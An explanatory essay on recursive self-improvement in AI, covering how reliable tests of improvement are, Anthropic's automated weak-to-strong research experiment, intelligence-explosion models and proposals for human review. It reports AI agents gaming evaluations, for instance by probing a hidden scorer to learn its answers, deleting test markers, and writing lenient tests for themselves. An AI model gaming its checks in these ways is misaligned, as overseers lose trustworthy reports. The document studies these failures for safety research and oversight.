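In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe every self-improvement loop as a claim that some signal can replace human judgment. They conclude that the quality of that signal limits how far the loop can improve. Across the papers they reviewed, they noticed that systems with stronger tests improved themselves more, but they didn't measure this pattern. A loop with a poor test may still find improvements by luck, but it will also keep bad changes, and nobody will be able to tell which are which.

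### Five kinds of test

The survey orders tests by reliability, from formal proof down to self-assessment. It groups benchmarks with other tests that run code, but benchmarks are easier to game than hidden tests, so it makes sense to separate them. From hardest to easiest to fool, the tests are:

1. **Formal proof.** A sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, although people may have asked for a proof of the wrong statement.
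2. **Running code against hidden tests.** A program can't argue its way past a failed test, but it can pass and still be wrong in cases the tests omit. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with a small coding agent in which the project's own tests rejected only 25.3 per cent of the revisions that changed the agent's behaviour. A test suite built to catch such changes rejected 59.9 per cent.
3. **Benchmarks.** These often run code too, but the tasks are fixed and widely known. A system can specialise in them or may have seen the answers in training.
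4. **A separate model as judge.** A model can grade an essay or a research plan, which no simple program can. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which model judges agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time but favoured longer answers and their own writing. In other work they cite, systems optimised hard against a learned judge got better at first and then worse, while their scores suggested progress.
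5. **The system judging itself.** This is cheap and works for any task, but the author and the judge make the same mistakes. In an experiment called the Mirror Loop, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, and the amount that changed fell by 55 per cent. One outside check in the third round got them moving again.

The tests that are hardest to fool cover the fewest tasks, and even a test that looks objective can be unreliable. For example, a robot can check its own grasp with a sensor, but *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sensor may miss a failure. If it does, training reinforces the faulty movement, and the robot repeats it on real objects.

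Adding a second judge helps less than one might expect if both judges have the same preferences. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a review of 114 self-improvement studies, express the problem as

$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} + \lambda\,(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{start}})$$

where $b$ is the number of points that the first judge's bias adds to a system's score, and $\lambda$ is the share of that bias in the second judge. Suppose a loop learns to write longer answers, and the first judge's liking for length adds 6 points. If the second judge is half as biased, it will report 3 points of improvement that don't exist. In one self-play experiment they discuss, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. Judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers.

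### How bad changes get through a good test

Suppose a loop produces 1,000 proposals, of which one in ten is a real improvement. The test passes 90 per cent of the real improvements and 5 per cent of the rest. It therefore accepts 90 real improvements and 45 other changes, so the share of accepted changes that are not improvements is

$$\frac{900 \times 0.05}{100 \times 0.90 + 900 \times 0.05} = \frac{45}{135} = \frac{1}{3}$$

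This happens even though the test is wrong about only 55 of the 1,000 proposals. Many of the 45 may be harmless, but each can have side effects that the test doesn't measure.

The share of accepted changes that are real improvements falls as real improvements become harder to find. If only one proposal in fifty is a real improvement, the same test accepts 18 real improvements and 49 other changes. Developers could make the test stricter, but Pu and colleagues note that it may then also reject more of the real improvements.

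The calculation assumes that each worthless idea gets one attempt. An agent that submits 20 slightly different versions has a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes ($1 - 0.95^{20}$), if the test's errors are independent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng work out an extreme case in which no proposal is any better than the original system. Every score contains some random error, and the loop accepts any proposal that beats the current best. The chance that the $i$th score is the highest so far is $1/i$, so with $N$ proposals the expected number of accepted changes is

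$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N+1}$$

On average, 25 worthless proposals lead to 2.9 accepted changes, and 1,000 lead to 6.5. After 99 proposals, the best score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the original score. If the random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the developers will see a gain of about 5 points, but a fresh test would show no gain on average.

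Real loops may do better than this. Different versions of a system attempt the same tasks, so they share some errors, which cancel out when the versions are compared. Studies of the ImageNet image benchmark and Kaggle competition test sets, which researchers have reused many times, have also found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. But an agent that deliberately studies how its scores respond to changes can exploit a test much faster than it would by chance.

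Developers can limit this by giving the search as little information as possible. A method called REUSE returns only whether the test accepted a proposal, and divides a fixed allowance for errors among all the decisions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that in the designers' experiments, false acceptances fell from as much as 20.7 per cent under existing methods to zero. The limit on errors is guaranteed only if the test was independent of the system at the start and no information from the test except its decisions gets out.

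### Keeping the test out of the loop's reach

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao et al., 2026) examines agents that repeatedly rewrote both their rules for a task and the tests of those rules. The scores the agents gave themselves could stay almost perfect while their performance on a sealed test fell or remained low. Weaker agents tended to write easy tests and damage strategies that had worked before. Stronger agents were more stable but still misjudged the conditions they would face in use. The researchers conclude that agents can keep their own tests, provided that at least one signal for accepting changes is outside their control.

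If a loop can alter its test, its scores from different rounds are also no longer comparable, because they may rise only because the grader became more lenient. In the Chen, Zhu and Zheng review, 90 studies call their own system RSI, and 14 of these let the system change its evaluator, grading rubric or tests. Eight of those 14 report no fixed outside reference for the changes. A system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine uses a sensible compromise. Its graders can evolve, but each replacement has to do well against fixed objective answers or human labels.

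A system can game a test even when it has no access to it. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on a hidden test by deleting the markers that the test relied on. The objective may also be wrong, or become wrong later. Chen and colleagues warn that a loop can run stably and without gaming its test while it optimises something no longer worth optimising, and that nothing the loop measures will reveal this. The test should therefore be open to change, but only by people outside the loop.

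### Nine agents and an alignment problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that shows how much a loop can achieve with a good score to aim at, and how hard it is to protect that score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher represents people who will have to supervise AI more capable than they are.

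The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. The weak model labelled the training examples, with some mistakes, and the agents looked for ways to train the strong model on these labels without passing on the mistakes. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

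If the weak teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a method that reaches 70 per cent scores 0.5.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum recovered 97 per cent in five days. This took 800 hours of agent work and cost about $18,000. People had given each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Agents without such directions quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered much less, though still almost three times as much as the researchers.

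The agents also found shortcuts, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- On maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher.
- On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.
- Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept whichever model scored best.
- Some worked out the hidden answers. They changed their prediction for one test example, left the rest alone, and checked whether the score went up.

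The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' workspace and put the scoring on a remote server. The agents couldn't alter the test, but they could learn its answers by making enough submissions. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that used shortcuts, such as those on the maths and coding tasks.

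The 97 per cent figure is probably inflated, because the agents could submit as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had essentially become part of the search. Their tests on other kinds of task are better evidence. With some retuning, the best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in maths and 47 per cent in coding. Another leading method recovered 75 per cent in maths but made the coding results worse.

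The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by half a point, which was within random variation. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied it poorly, so this single attempt doesn't show that such methods can't work on large models.

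In a later study with better results, Anthropic asked Claude to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Claude closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, and the best methods also worked on tests it had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 then spent 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training. Some failures are also so rare or new that nobody has a benchmark for them.

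### When nobody can score the result

Wen and colleagues conclude that agents can already do useful research when a program can score the result. The hard part is then designing a score that agents can improve without exploiting it.

Much alignment research has no such score. For example, a company may want to know whether a model would cooperate with being shut down in a situation that has never occurred. Agents could raise the model's score on a questionnaire about shutdown, but the questionnaire may not predict what the model would do. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge problems like this. That might work, but people would still need an independent way to check the new judges' answers, which they lack now.

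An optimist can reply that judging is often easier than doing. A proof may take months to find but seconds to check, and a manager can recognise a good design without being able to produce it. The experiment partly supports this, since Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. If this remains true, people could supervise researchers much more capable than themselves.

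The reply holds when the judge has the evidence and a wrong answer looks different from a right one. It is weaker when the judge has to notice something missing, or when the consequences appear much later. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals that reviewers had rated for soundness. Twelve leading models all tended to judge the proposals too optimistically.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng ran into the same problem in their own review. An AI assistant first recorded what each study had tested, and a person then did the same for a random sample without seeing its answers. The assistant and the person disagreed 177 times, and a third reader, who didn't know which answers were the person's, sided with the person in 174 of those cases. In the final sample of 29 studies, the assistant had recorded that 66 per cent used a test that played no part in selecting changes, when the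 correct figure was 41 per cent.

A change is also harder to judge when the agent that wrote it is trying to pass the evaluation. Pu and colleagues cite audits of research agents in which auditors missed some ways of gaming the evaluation even though they had complete records and reran the results on unseen data. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for outcomes will eventually produce ideas that people can't easily verify, and they suggest training agents to keep their work understandable.

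### Showing that a new updater is better

A better final system does not prove that the updater improved, because an unchanged updater could produce one if it had more time or an easier starting point. Pu and colleagues propose a comparison that rules out these explanations by giving the old and new updaters the same starting system, budget and outside tests.

Matching the systems' starting scores is not enough to compare two updaters fairly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng imagine two systems that both score zero, where any updater would raise the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.8. If researchers observe the old updater only on the first system and the new one only on the second, the new one looks 0.7 better, although the updaters are equally good. More data from the same runs can't correct this, because neither updater has been observed on the other system.

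In the review, 26 studies claim a better updater. Of these, 23 report some related comparison, but only 4 use identical starting systems and matched budgets. One of the 4 is MetaRSI, a system that revises its own improvement procedure. From the same start, the revised procedure added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Another 7 studies compare a run in which the updater can change with one in which it can't. This tests whether letting the updater change is worthwhile, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the new updater, because the two runs soon have different systems to work on. In robotics, Luo and colleagues found no physical study that isolated a gain from recursion.

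Researchers also seldom check whether a result was luck. Only 20 of the 90 RSI studies ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the outcomes independently. A fair comparison of computing time also has to include the time spent finding the new updater. If finding it took 100 hours and each use saves 5, it takes 20 uses to recover that time.

### Testing capability, safety and control together

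Even a fair comparison usually shows only that the new updater produces more capable systems. Someone deciding whether to adopt it also needs to know whether those systems remain safe and people can still stop and correct them. Across six systems that reuse a revised updater, Pu and colleagues found more direct evidence about capability than about safety and human control combined. MetaRSI includes the comparison of updaters described above, but its designers specify its protections as part of the architecture, and Pu and colleagues report no test of whether people could intervene effectively.

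Researchers who study more than one of these questions often do so under different conditions. In one study of methods for controlling untrusted AI, researchers measured usefulness with GPT-4 and safety with separate policies designed to attack the system. In a study of self-improving personal assistants, researchers tested a safety monitor on recordings of earlier runs, so the results don't show how the assistants would have developed with the monitor running.

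The share of runs that meet every requirement is hard to work out from separate results for each one. If 90 per cent of runs become more capable, 90 per cent stay safe and 90 per cent remain under human control, the share that does all three could be from 70 to 90 per cent, depending on how much the failures overlap. If the most capable runs become unsafe, selecting for capability would favour unsafe runs. Pu and colleagues therefore propose following each run through its successive versions and counting it as a success only if it meets every requirement at every check. A run that leaks private data halfway through would fail, even if its first and last versions met every requirement.

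## How the speed of the loop limits human review

Checking a self-improving system at every stage takes time, and a fast loop leaves little. Two weeks may be enough to review a model that took six months to build, but an agent that edits itself every three minutes would produce thousands of new versions in that time. The philosopher Toby Ord analyses the length of each round of improvement in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Ord is writing about runaway growth, which he doubts scaffold edits alone could produce, but the length of a round also determines how much time reviewers get.

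### Growth that reaches infinity

Many mathematical models of RSI start from one equation. If $A$ is AI capability and $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which it improves, then

$$\dot{A} = kA^{r}$$

The constant $k$ sets the overall pace, and $r$ determines how strongly progress depends on the capability already reached. If $r = 0$, capability rises at a steady rate. If $r = 1$, it grows exponentially. If $r$ is greater than 1, it reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Starting from capability $A_0$, the date is

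$$t^{*} = \frac{A_0^{\,1-r}}{k\,(r-1)}$$

Suppose capability starts at 1 and $k$ is 0.5 per year. With $r = 1$, capability doubles every 1.4 years. With $r = 2$, the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, and capability becomes infinite after two years.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Something would stop the process first, such as a limit on how efficient software can be. The equation could still describe a period of extremely fast progress before then.

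### What changes when improvement comes in rounds

The equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every small gain in capability immediately sped up the research. In practice, a better model contributes nothing to the next round until someone has trained it and put it to work. Ord therefore counts rounds instead:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

Here $A_n$ is capability after $n$ rounds and $f$ is the gain from one round. If $f(A) = A^2$, which corresponds to $r = 2$, capability starting at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million in the fifth round. If each round takes six months, this takes two and a half years. Capability remains finite at any given date, because only a finite number of rounds fit before then and each adds a finite amount.

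A singularity would need infinitely many rounds in a finite time. If $T_n$ is the generation time of round $n$, the sum

$$t_\infty = T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots$$

has to be finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, and steadily shorter rounds are not enough to meet it. If round $n$ takes $1/n$ years, a thousand rounds take about 7.5 years, a million take about 14.4, and the total keeps growing without limit.

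Ord takes an example that does meet the condition from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers have the job of doubling the speed of computers, and they run on those computers themselves. The first doubling takes them two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

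The size of each gain matters little. If the Zeno condition holds, adding one unit of capability per round is enough to produce a singularity, but if it doesn't hold, no gain per round is large enough.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while generation times were shrinking, become a very fast exponential once they reached their minimum, and finally level off.

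A compulsory human review would also keep rounds from becoming arbitrarily short. If every round in Solomonoff's example included a two-week review, the first ten doublings would take about 4.4 years instead of just under 4, and there would be no singularity. After that, rounds would consist almost entirely of review, but 26 of them would still fit into a year, making computers 67 million times as fast. To keep such a loop manageable, people would also have to limit how much each round may change.

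### From scaffolds to chip factories

According to Ord, generation times vary widely. Designing a better scaffold can take seconds, and designing better pretraining takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on today's chips, would take decades.

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three types of intelligence explosion by how much of this chain AI improves. In a software explosion, AI finds better algorithms and training methods for existing chips. In the next type, AI also improves chip technology. In the broadest type, AI and robots also expand chip production by building more factories and the equipment for them.

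A software explosion would give outsiders the fewest chances to intervene. It could happen inside one company, on computers the company already has, without new construction or unusual purchases. The people best placed to stop it would be the company's managers and staff, and whoever could cut off the company's computing power. A regulator would have to know what was happening inside the company to act in time.

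Improving chip technology involves more firms. Someone has to manufacture a new design, often with machines from a handful of suppliers, and install the finished chips before they can speed up any research. Governments can refuse export licences, and suppliers can refuse orders. Manufacturing and installation also take months or years, which gives people time to notice.

Expanding chip production would be the easiest to see and probably the easiest to delay, because factories need land, electricity and permits. Data centres have similar needs, and local opposition has already stopped some of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American projects that developers cancelled after local pushback in the first three months of 2026.

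However, blocking a factory does not affect a software loop that runs on existing chips. Better models also bring in revenue that companies can spend on more computing power. People who want to slow the whole process would have to be able to intervene in software as well as in construction.

### What a two-week review costs

If a round takes time $T$ and a review adds time $R$, each round takes $1 + R/T$ times as long as before. The table shows how much a two-week review slows rounds of different lengths.

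| Round without review | Round with review | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years, for new chip-making equipment | 20 years and 2 weeks | 0.2 per cent longer |
| 6 months, for a new model | 6½ months | 8 per cent longer |
| 1 week, for a small retraining run | 3 weeks | 3 times as long |
| 3 minutes, for a scaffold edit | 2 weeks | About 6,700 times as long |

Suppose a loop with six-month rounds and a loop with one-week rounds would each make a model 2.8 times as capable in a year. Adding a two-week review to every round would reduce that to about 2.6 times for the slower loop and 1.4 times for the faster one. A company whose rival skipped reviews could probably accept the smaller loss but would find the larger one very hard to accept, so the pressure to drop review grows as rounds get shorter.

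Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives another reason to expect this pressure. His model has a reproduction number, $\mathcal{R}$, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, a small gain in research ability leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle. If it is below 1, the effect dies away. However much research a company does, such a gain can't grow at a rate faster than

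$$\frac{\ln \mathcal{R}}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the time before an improvement feeds back into research. With $\mathcal{R} = 1.5$ and six-month cycles, an initial gain grows at most 2.25-fold in a year. With one-month cycles, it could grow 130-fold. A company that already does research very quickly can therefore go much faster only by strengthening the feedback or shortening the cycle, and review is part of the cycle.

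A company could avoid the delay by starting the next round while reviewers are still checking the last one. If a review takes two weeks and each round takes one week, two more rounds would have built on a fault by the time reviewers found it. The company could restore an old copy and lose a few weeks of work. If each round takes three minutes, there would be about 6,700 later versions, and the faulty ones might already have written bad data or instructions into other systems. Reviewing in parallel is reasonable only if the loop runs in isolation and people can reliably undo its changes.

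Reviewers could also examine many rounds together. Pausing for two weeks after every 26 one-week rounds would add only 8 per cent to the total time, the same as pausing for two weeks after a six-month round. But reviewers would have to understand 26 rounds of changes in those two weeks, and a harmful change could be in effect for almost six months before they looked at it.

### Could software progress run away by itself?

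A software explosion would leave people the least time, so it matters whether one is possible. The case for it rests on how research labour would grow once AI could do all the research. Ord sets out the argument with an equation from growth economics:

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $L$ is research labour and $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, labour equals computing power $C$ times software efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting $L = CA$ gives

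$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, the exponent of $A$ is greater than 1, and software progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added more chips.

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that this is plausible. Their case depends on whether software efficiency has grown faster than the research effort behind it. If it has, returns to research are high enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Cunningham and colleagues use rough estimates in which both have tripled each year. The ratio of the two growth rates is then 1, exactly at the threshold, so a small error in either estimate would change the answer.

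Those estimates of research effort also include computing power for experiments, which would not grow in a purely software-driven loop. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson examines what happens if labour can only partly replace it. A standard formula, here with equal weights, is

$$\text{pace} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

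where $L$ and $C$ are multiples of today's levels. When $\rho$ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. With $\rho = -0.2$ and no additional chips, even unlimited superintelligent labour could make progress only about 30 times as fast as now.

The result is very sensitive to $\rho$. The maximum speedup is 2 times when $\rho$ is $-1$ and about 1,000 times when it is $-0.1$. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives conflicting estimates, which leave open whether the limit is low, high or nonexistent. A limit of 30 times would prevent a singularity but still allow progress far too fast for present methods of review.

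Training time is a firmer obstacle, because companies periodically have to train a new model from scratch. Davidson's rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates the delay. If training initially takes 100 days, a software explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than 10 months except under very extreme assumptions. If training initially takes 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than 7 months.

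Retraining doesn't stop the acceleration in this analysis, because a company can use better software to shorten its training runs. But it gives overseers some time. A two-week review would add 14 per cent to a 100-day training run and 47 per cent to a 30-day one, so the practice of reviewing every new model would be much easier to establish while training runs were still long.

Adding AI researchers may also help less than the equation implies. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, make them, test them and repeat. Some steps in AI experiments also have to wait for earlier results, and a million AI researchers would need some way to avoid repeating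 one another's work.

Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how quickly people and AI get better at dividing research into simultaneous tasks. If this ability grows as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual prediction of an explosion stands. If it grows somewhat more slowly, the explosion is slower. If it grows more slowly still, automation might raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell expects a large initial jump because agents can share code and experiment records instantly. Trammell still thinks automated research would probably produce a technological explosion.

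A shortage of good data could also slow the loop. Companies now get much of their best data from human experts, who can't supply examples of work better than their own. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that this would slow an explosion but argues that AI could produce better data itself, as it already does in some kinds of reinforcement learning.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is now strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that the feedback becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

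Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost no effect on their productivity, each point since then has raised it by about 9 per cent ($1.09^{16} \approx 4$), which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they expect the benefit per point to be rising, so the latest points may have added considerably more.

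They also describe how an acceleration could be real but temporary. If AI can improve only some of the processes involved in training, the others eventually limit the overall speed, as in Amdahl's law. A single process can also reach a ceiling. For example, software that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

Whitfill and Cunningham summarised the work in METR's July 2026 note on the economics of RSI. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks and wrote that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". METR reviews such notes less than its main research, and they don't necessarily represent its official view. Ord is somewhat more sceptical. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded the same month, he said that RSI probably won't set off an intelligence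 explosion, though he still finds one credible.

### Why measurements may not settle the question

Ord explains that measuring the feedback in a laboratory can't show whether an explosion has begun without strong assumptions about how growth will continue. Whether there is a singularity depends on the entire future course of growth, but a measurement covers only part of it, and the feedback could later weaken or strengthen. He accepts that local measurements are evidence, but thinks people should also look at how the feedback is changing and how far generation times could still fall.

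For example, suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continues, capability after $t$ months is about $e^{0.05t^2}$ times its starting level. That is roughly 1,300 times after a year, and it remains finite at every later date, although the early growth looks like the start of a singularity.

The choice of measure can also mislead. METR's time horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take people. Ord points out that this number could go to infinity just because a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. The system might still be worse than a person at learning something new.

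Fast progress doesn't prove that a loop is running away either. Burtsev shows that a company can speed up by hiring people and buying chips while $\mathcal{R}$ stays below 1. A loop that has just passed 1 may also look like ordinary acceleration for some time.

Inspecting companies one at a time could also miss a runaway process that they share. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Each company alone would produce less than one new unit for each existing one, but together they produce 1.1. An overseer would have to track how quickly ideas, staff and software move between companies as well as what happens inside them.

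### Ten times faster without an explosion

People may not need to settle whether an explosion is under way before acting. Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous even if the growth curve kept its ordinary shape, because each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Safety research and public institutions might not keep up. Successive models could also differ so much in capability that society would have little chance to learn from the problems of moderately capable ones.

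If rounds became shorter in the same proportion, a six-month round would take about 18 days. A two-week review would then add 77 per cent to the length of a round, instead of 8 per cent. A company could therefore face strong pressure to cut its reviews even if no singularity was expected.

Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. This seems a good idea because it avoids having to measure intelligence. A company can record when it starts a training run and when it begins using the new model for research, and an auditor can check those dates. Reporting generation times would also reveal much less about a company's methods than disclosing its training recipe.

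The rules would have to define a round and require a separate figure for each loop, since a company may revise its scaffolds every day, retrain its models every few weeks and pretrain a new one twice a year. Companies should also report how much of each round they spent on review, because either faster chips or less testing can shorten a round. If pretraining rounds fell from six months to two while reviews fell from two weeks to two days, the regulator could see that the company had cut review time by a larger proportion than development time.

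Generation times don't show how much AI improves in each round. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for data that would help measure this, including how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With these data and the generation times, a regulator could see whether rounds were getting shorter, producing larger changes, or both, and could ask for longer reviews before the company got used to working without them.

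## Designs and laws for keeping people in charge of the loop

Reporting rules let a regulator see how fast a loop runs, but the company still chooses which loop to run. Other proposals would influence that choice by changing how engineers build the system or limiting what they may run. Some would require little more than paperwork, while others would remove much of the speed that makes RSI attractive.

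### People and AI doing the research together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that laboratories should pursue "co-improvement" instead of AI that improves itself. People and AI would work together at every stage of AI research, from choosing a problem to working out why an experiment failed. Laboratories would build benchmarks for how well models collaborate with researchers and train models to do better on them, as they already do for coding. The researchers should also become more capable in the process.

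A person would take part in every stage of such a loop, although nothing would enforce this. Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, expect co-improvement to be faster as well as safer, because people and AI are currently good at different things. They offer no measurements, but they point out that past breakthroughs, such as training the AlexNet network on the ImageNet collection of pictures, came after many dead ends, and that a good collaborator could shorten the search.

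Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In Anthropic's test of research decisions, Claude's suggestions usually beat the researcher's choice when the researcher was on an unhelpful detour and usually lost when the researcher had chosen well, as one would expect if researchers and Claude complement each other. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents did much better when people gave each one a different starting direction, but they also did far better than two researchers working without agents. People seem to have helped most by setting directions, which is much less than taking part at every stage.

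Co-improvement also holds a project back more as AI gets faster. If people do a tenth of the work at their present speed, Amdahl's law implies that the project can never go more than ten times as fast. Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas, and they expect successful co-improvement to end in a system that can improve itself. They are therefore describing a safer route to self-improving AI, which may be the faster route now but probably won't remain so.

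### Small changes that a system can take back

In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) propose building the limits into the system's architecture. Schmidhuber's earlier Gödel machine relied on proof, but this design does not. The system stores what it learns as many small pieces of knowledge. Each change it makes to itself must be small, tentative and reversible, and must add to what is there rather than overwrite it. The system keeps rating each change as it gains experience. Teachers control its growth by choosing what it learns, and they test whether it has understood.

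Thórisson and Steunebrink had already helped to build a prototype along these lines. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that starts from a small seed of knowledge and improves within boundaries its designers set. The program learned to hold a spoken dialogue by observing people.

There is also a theoretical reason to want boundaries. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers loops in which a checker has to approve every update, and finds that no checker can give reliable guarantees for all possible agents and changes. For example, if a checker were always right, someone could write a change that first runs the checker on its own code, then makes the agent worse if the checker approved it and better if the checker rejected it. Either answer would be wrong, so no such checker can exist. According to the paper, designers can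 recover the guarantees in a bounded setting. One way to block the change in this example is to give each change less running time than the checker needs, so that it cannot run the checker first.

The main drawback of the 2016 design is that it doesn't fit today's leading models. Training a neural network spreads each change across the weights, so an update isn't a separate addition and is hard to undo. A company that adopted the design now would have to give up most of what its models can do. The nearest practical equivalent is an agent that keeps a fixed model and saves what it learns as separate skills. Even then, an agent that saves 20 skills a day has 600 after a month, and removing one gets harder as others come to rely on it.

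### Dividing improvement among many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questions whether a single self-improving system is needed. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited resources. One service might produce training data, another might propose network designs, and another might test them. Together, these services could improve AI, including themselves, without any one of them rewriting itself.

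This limits what each system does but not the speed of the whole, which Drexler does not expect to be slow. It helps overseers because they can inspect or replace one service without stopping the rest, and can ask two independent services the same question. But services lose information when they pass work to one another, and customers may prefer one agent that handles everything. The market has partly moved toward such agents, since a single general model now does many jobs that Drexler's account would give to specialists.

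It also leaves a difficult borderline case, in which a company runs ten "services" on the same model with ten different prompts. The company would have formally divided the work, but all ten services would share the same weights and probably the same blind spots. One could also pass a trait to another through harmless-looking data, as the teacher model with a preference for owls did through its lists of numbers. To get the benefit of separation, the company would have to pay for different models with separate memories and permissions.

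### Who may approve what

Other proposals accept that AI will do much of the research and specify what people must still do. Cundy, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, start from a red line that a group of international scientists suggested in 2024. No AI system should be able to improve itself or another without "explicit human approval and assistance". Cundy and colleagues note that it is still unclear what makes approval meaningful, and recommend four safeguards for when AI agents do or greatly accelerate much of AI development:

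- Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even if AI does the training and testing.
- They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
- They should quickly tell their governments about any potentially catastrophic risks.
- They should prevent people and AI systems from stealing critical AI software, if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible.

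The last one matters because a thief could run the same loop with none of the original limits. It would also inconvenience researchers somewhat, since tight security restricts their own access. But the first is the most demanding, because a company that took it seriously would have to wait whenever its staff fell behind, while the others let the loop run at any speed.

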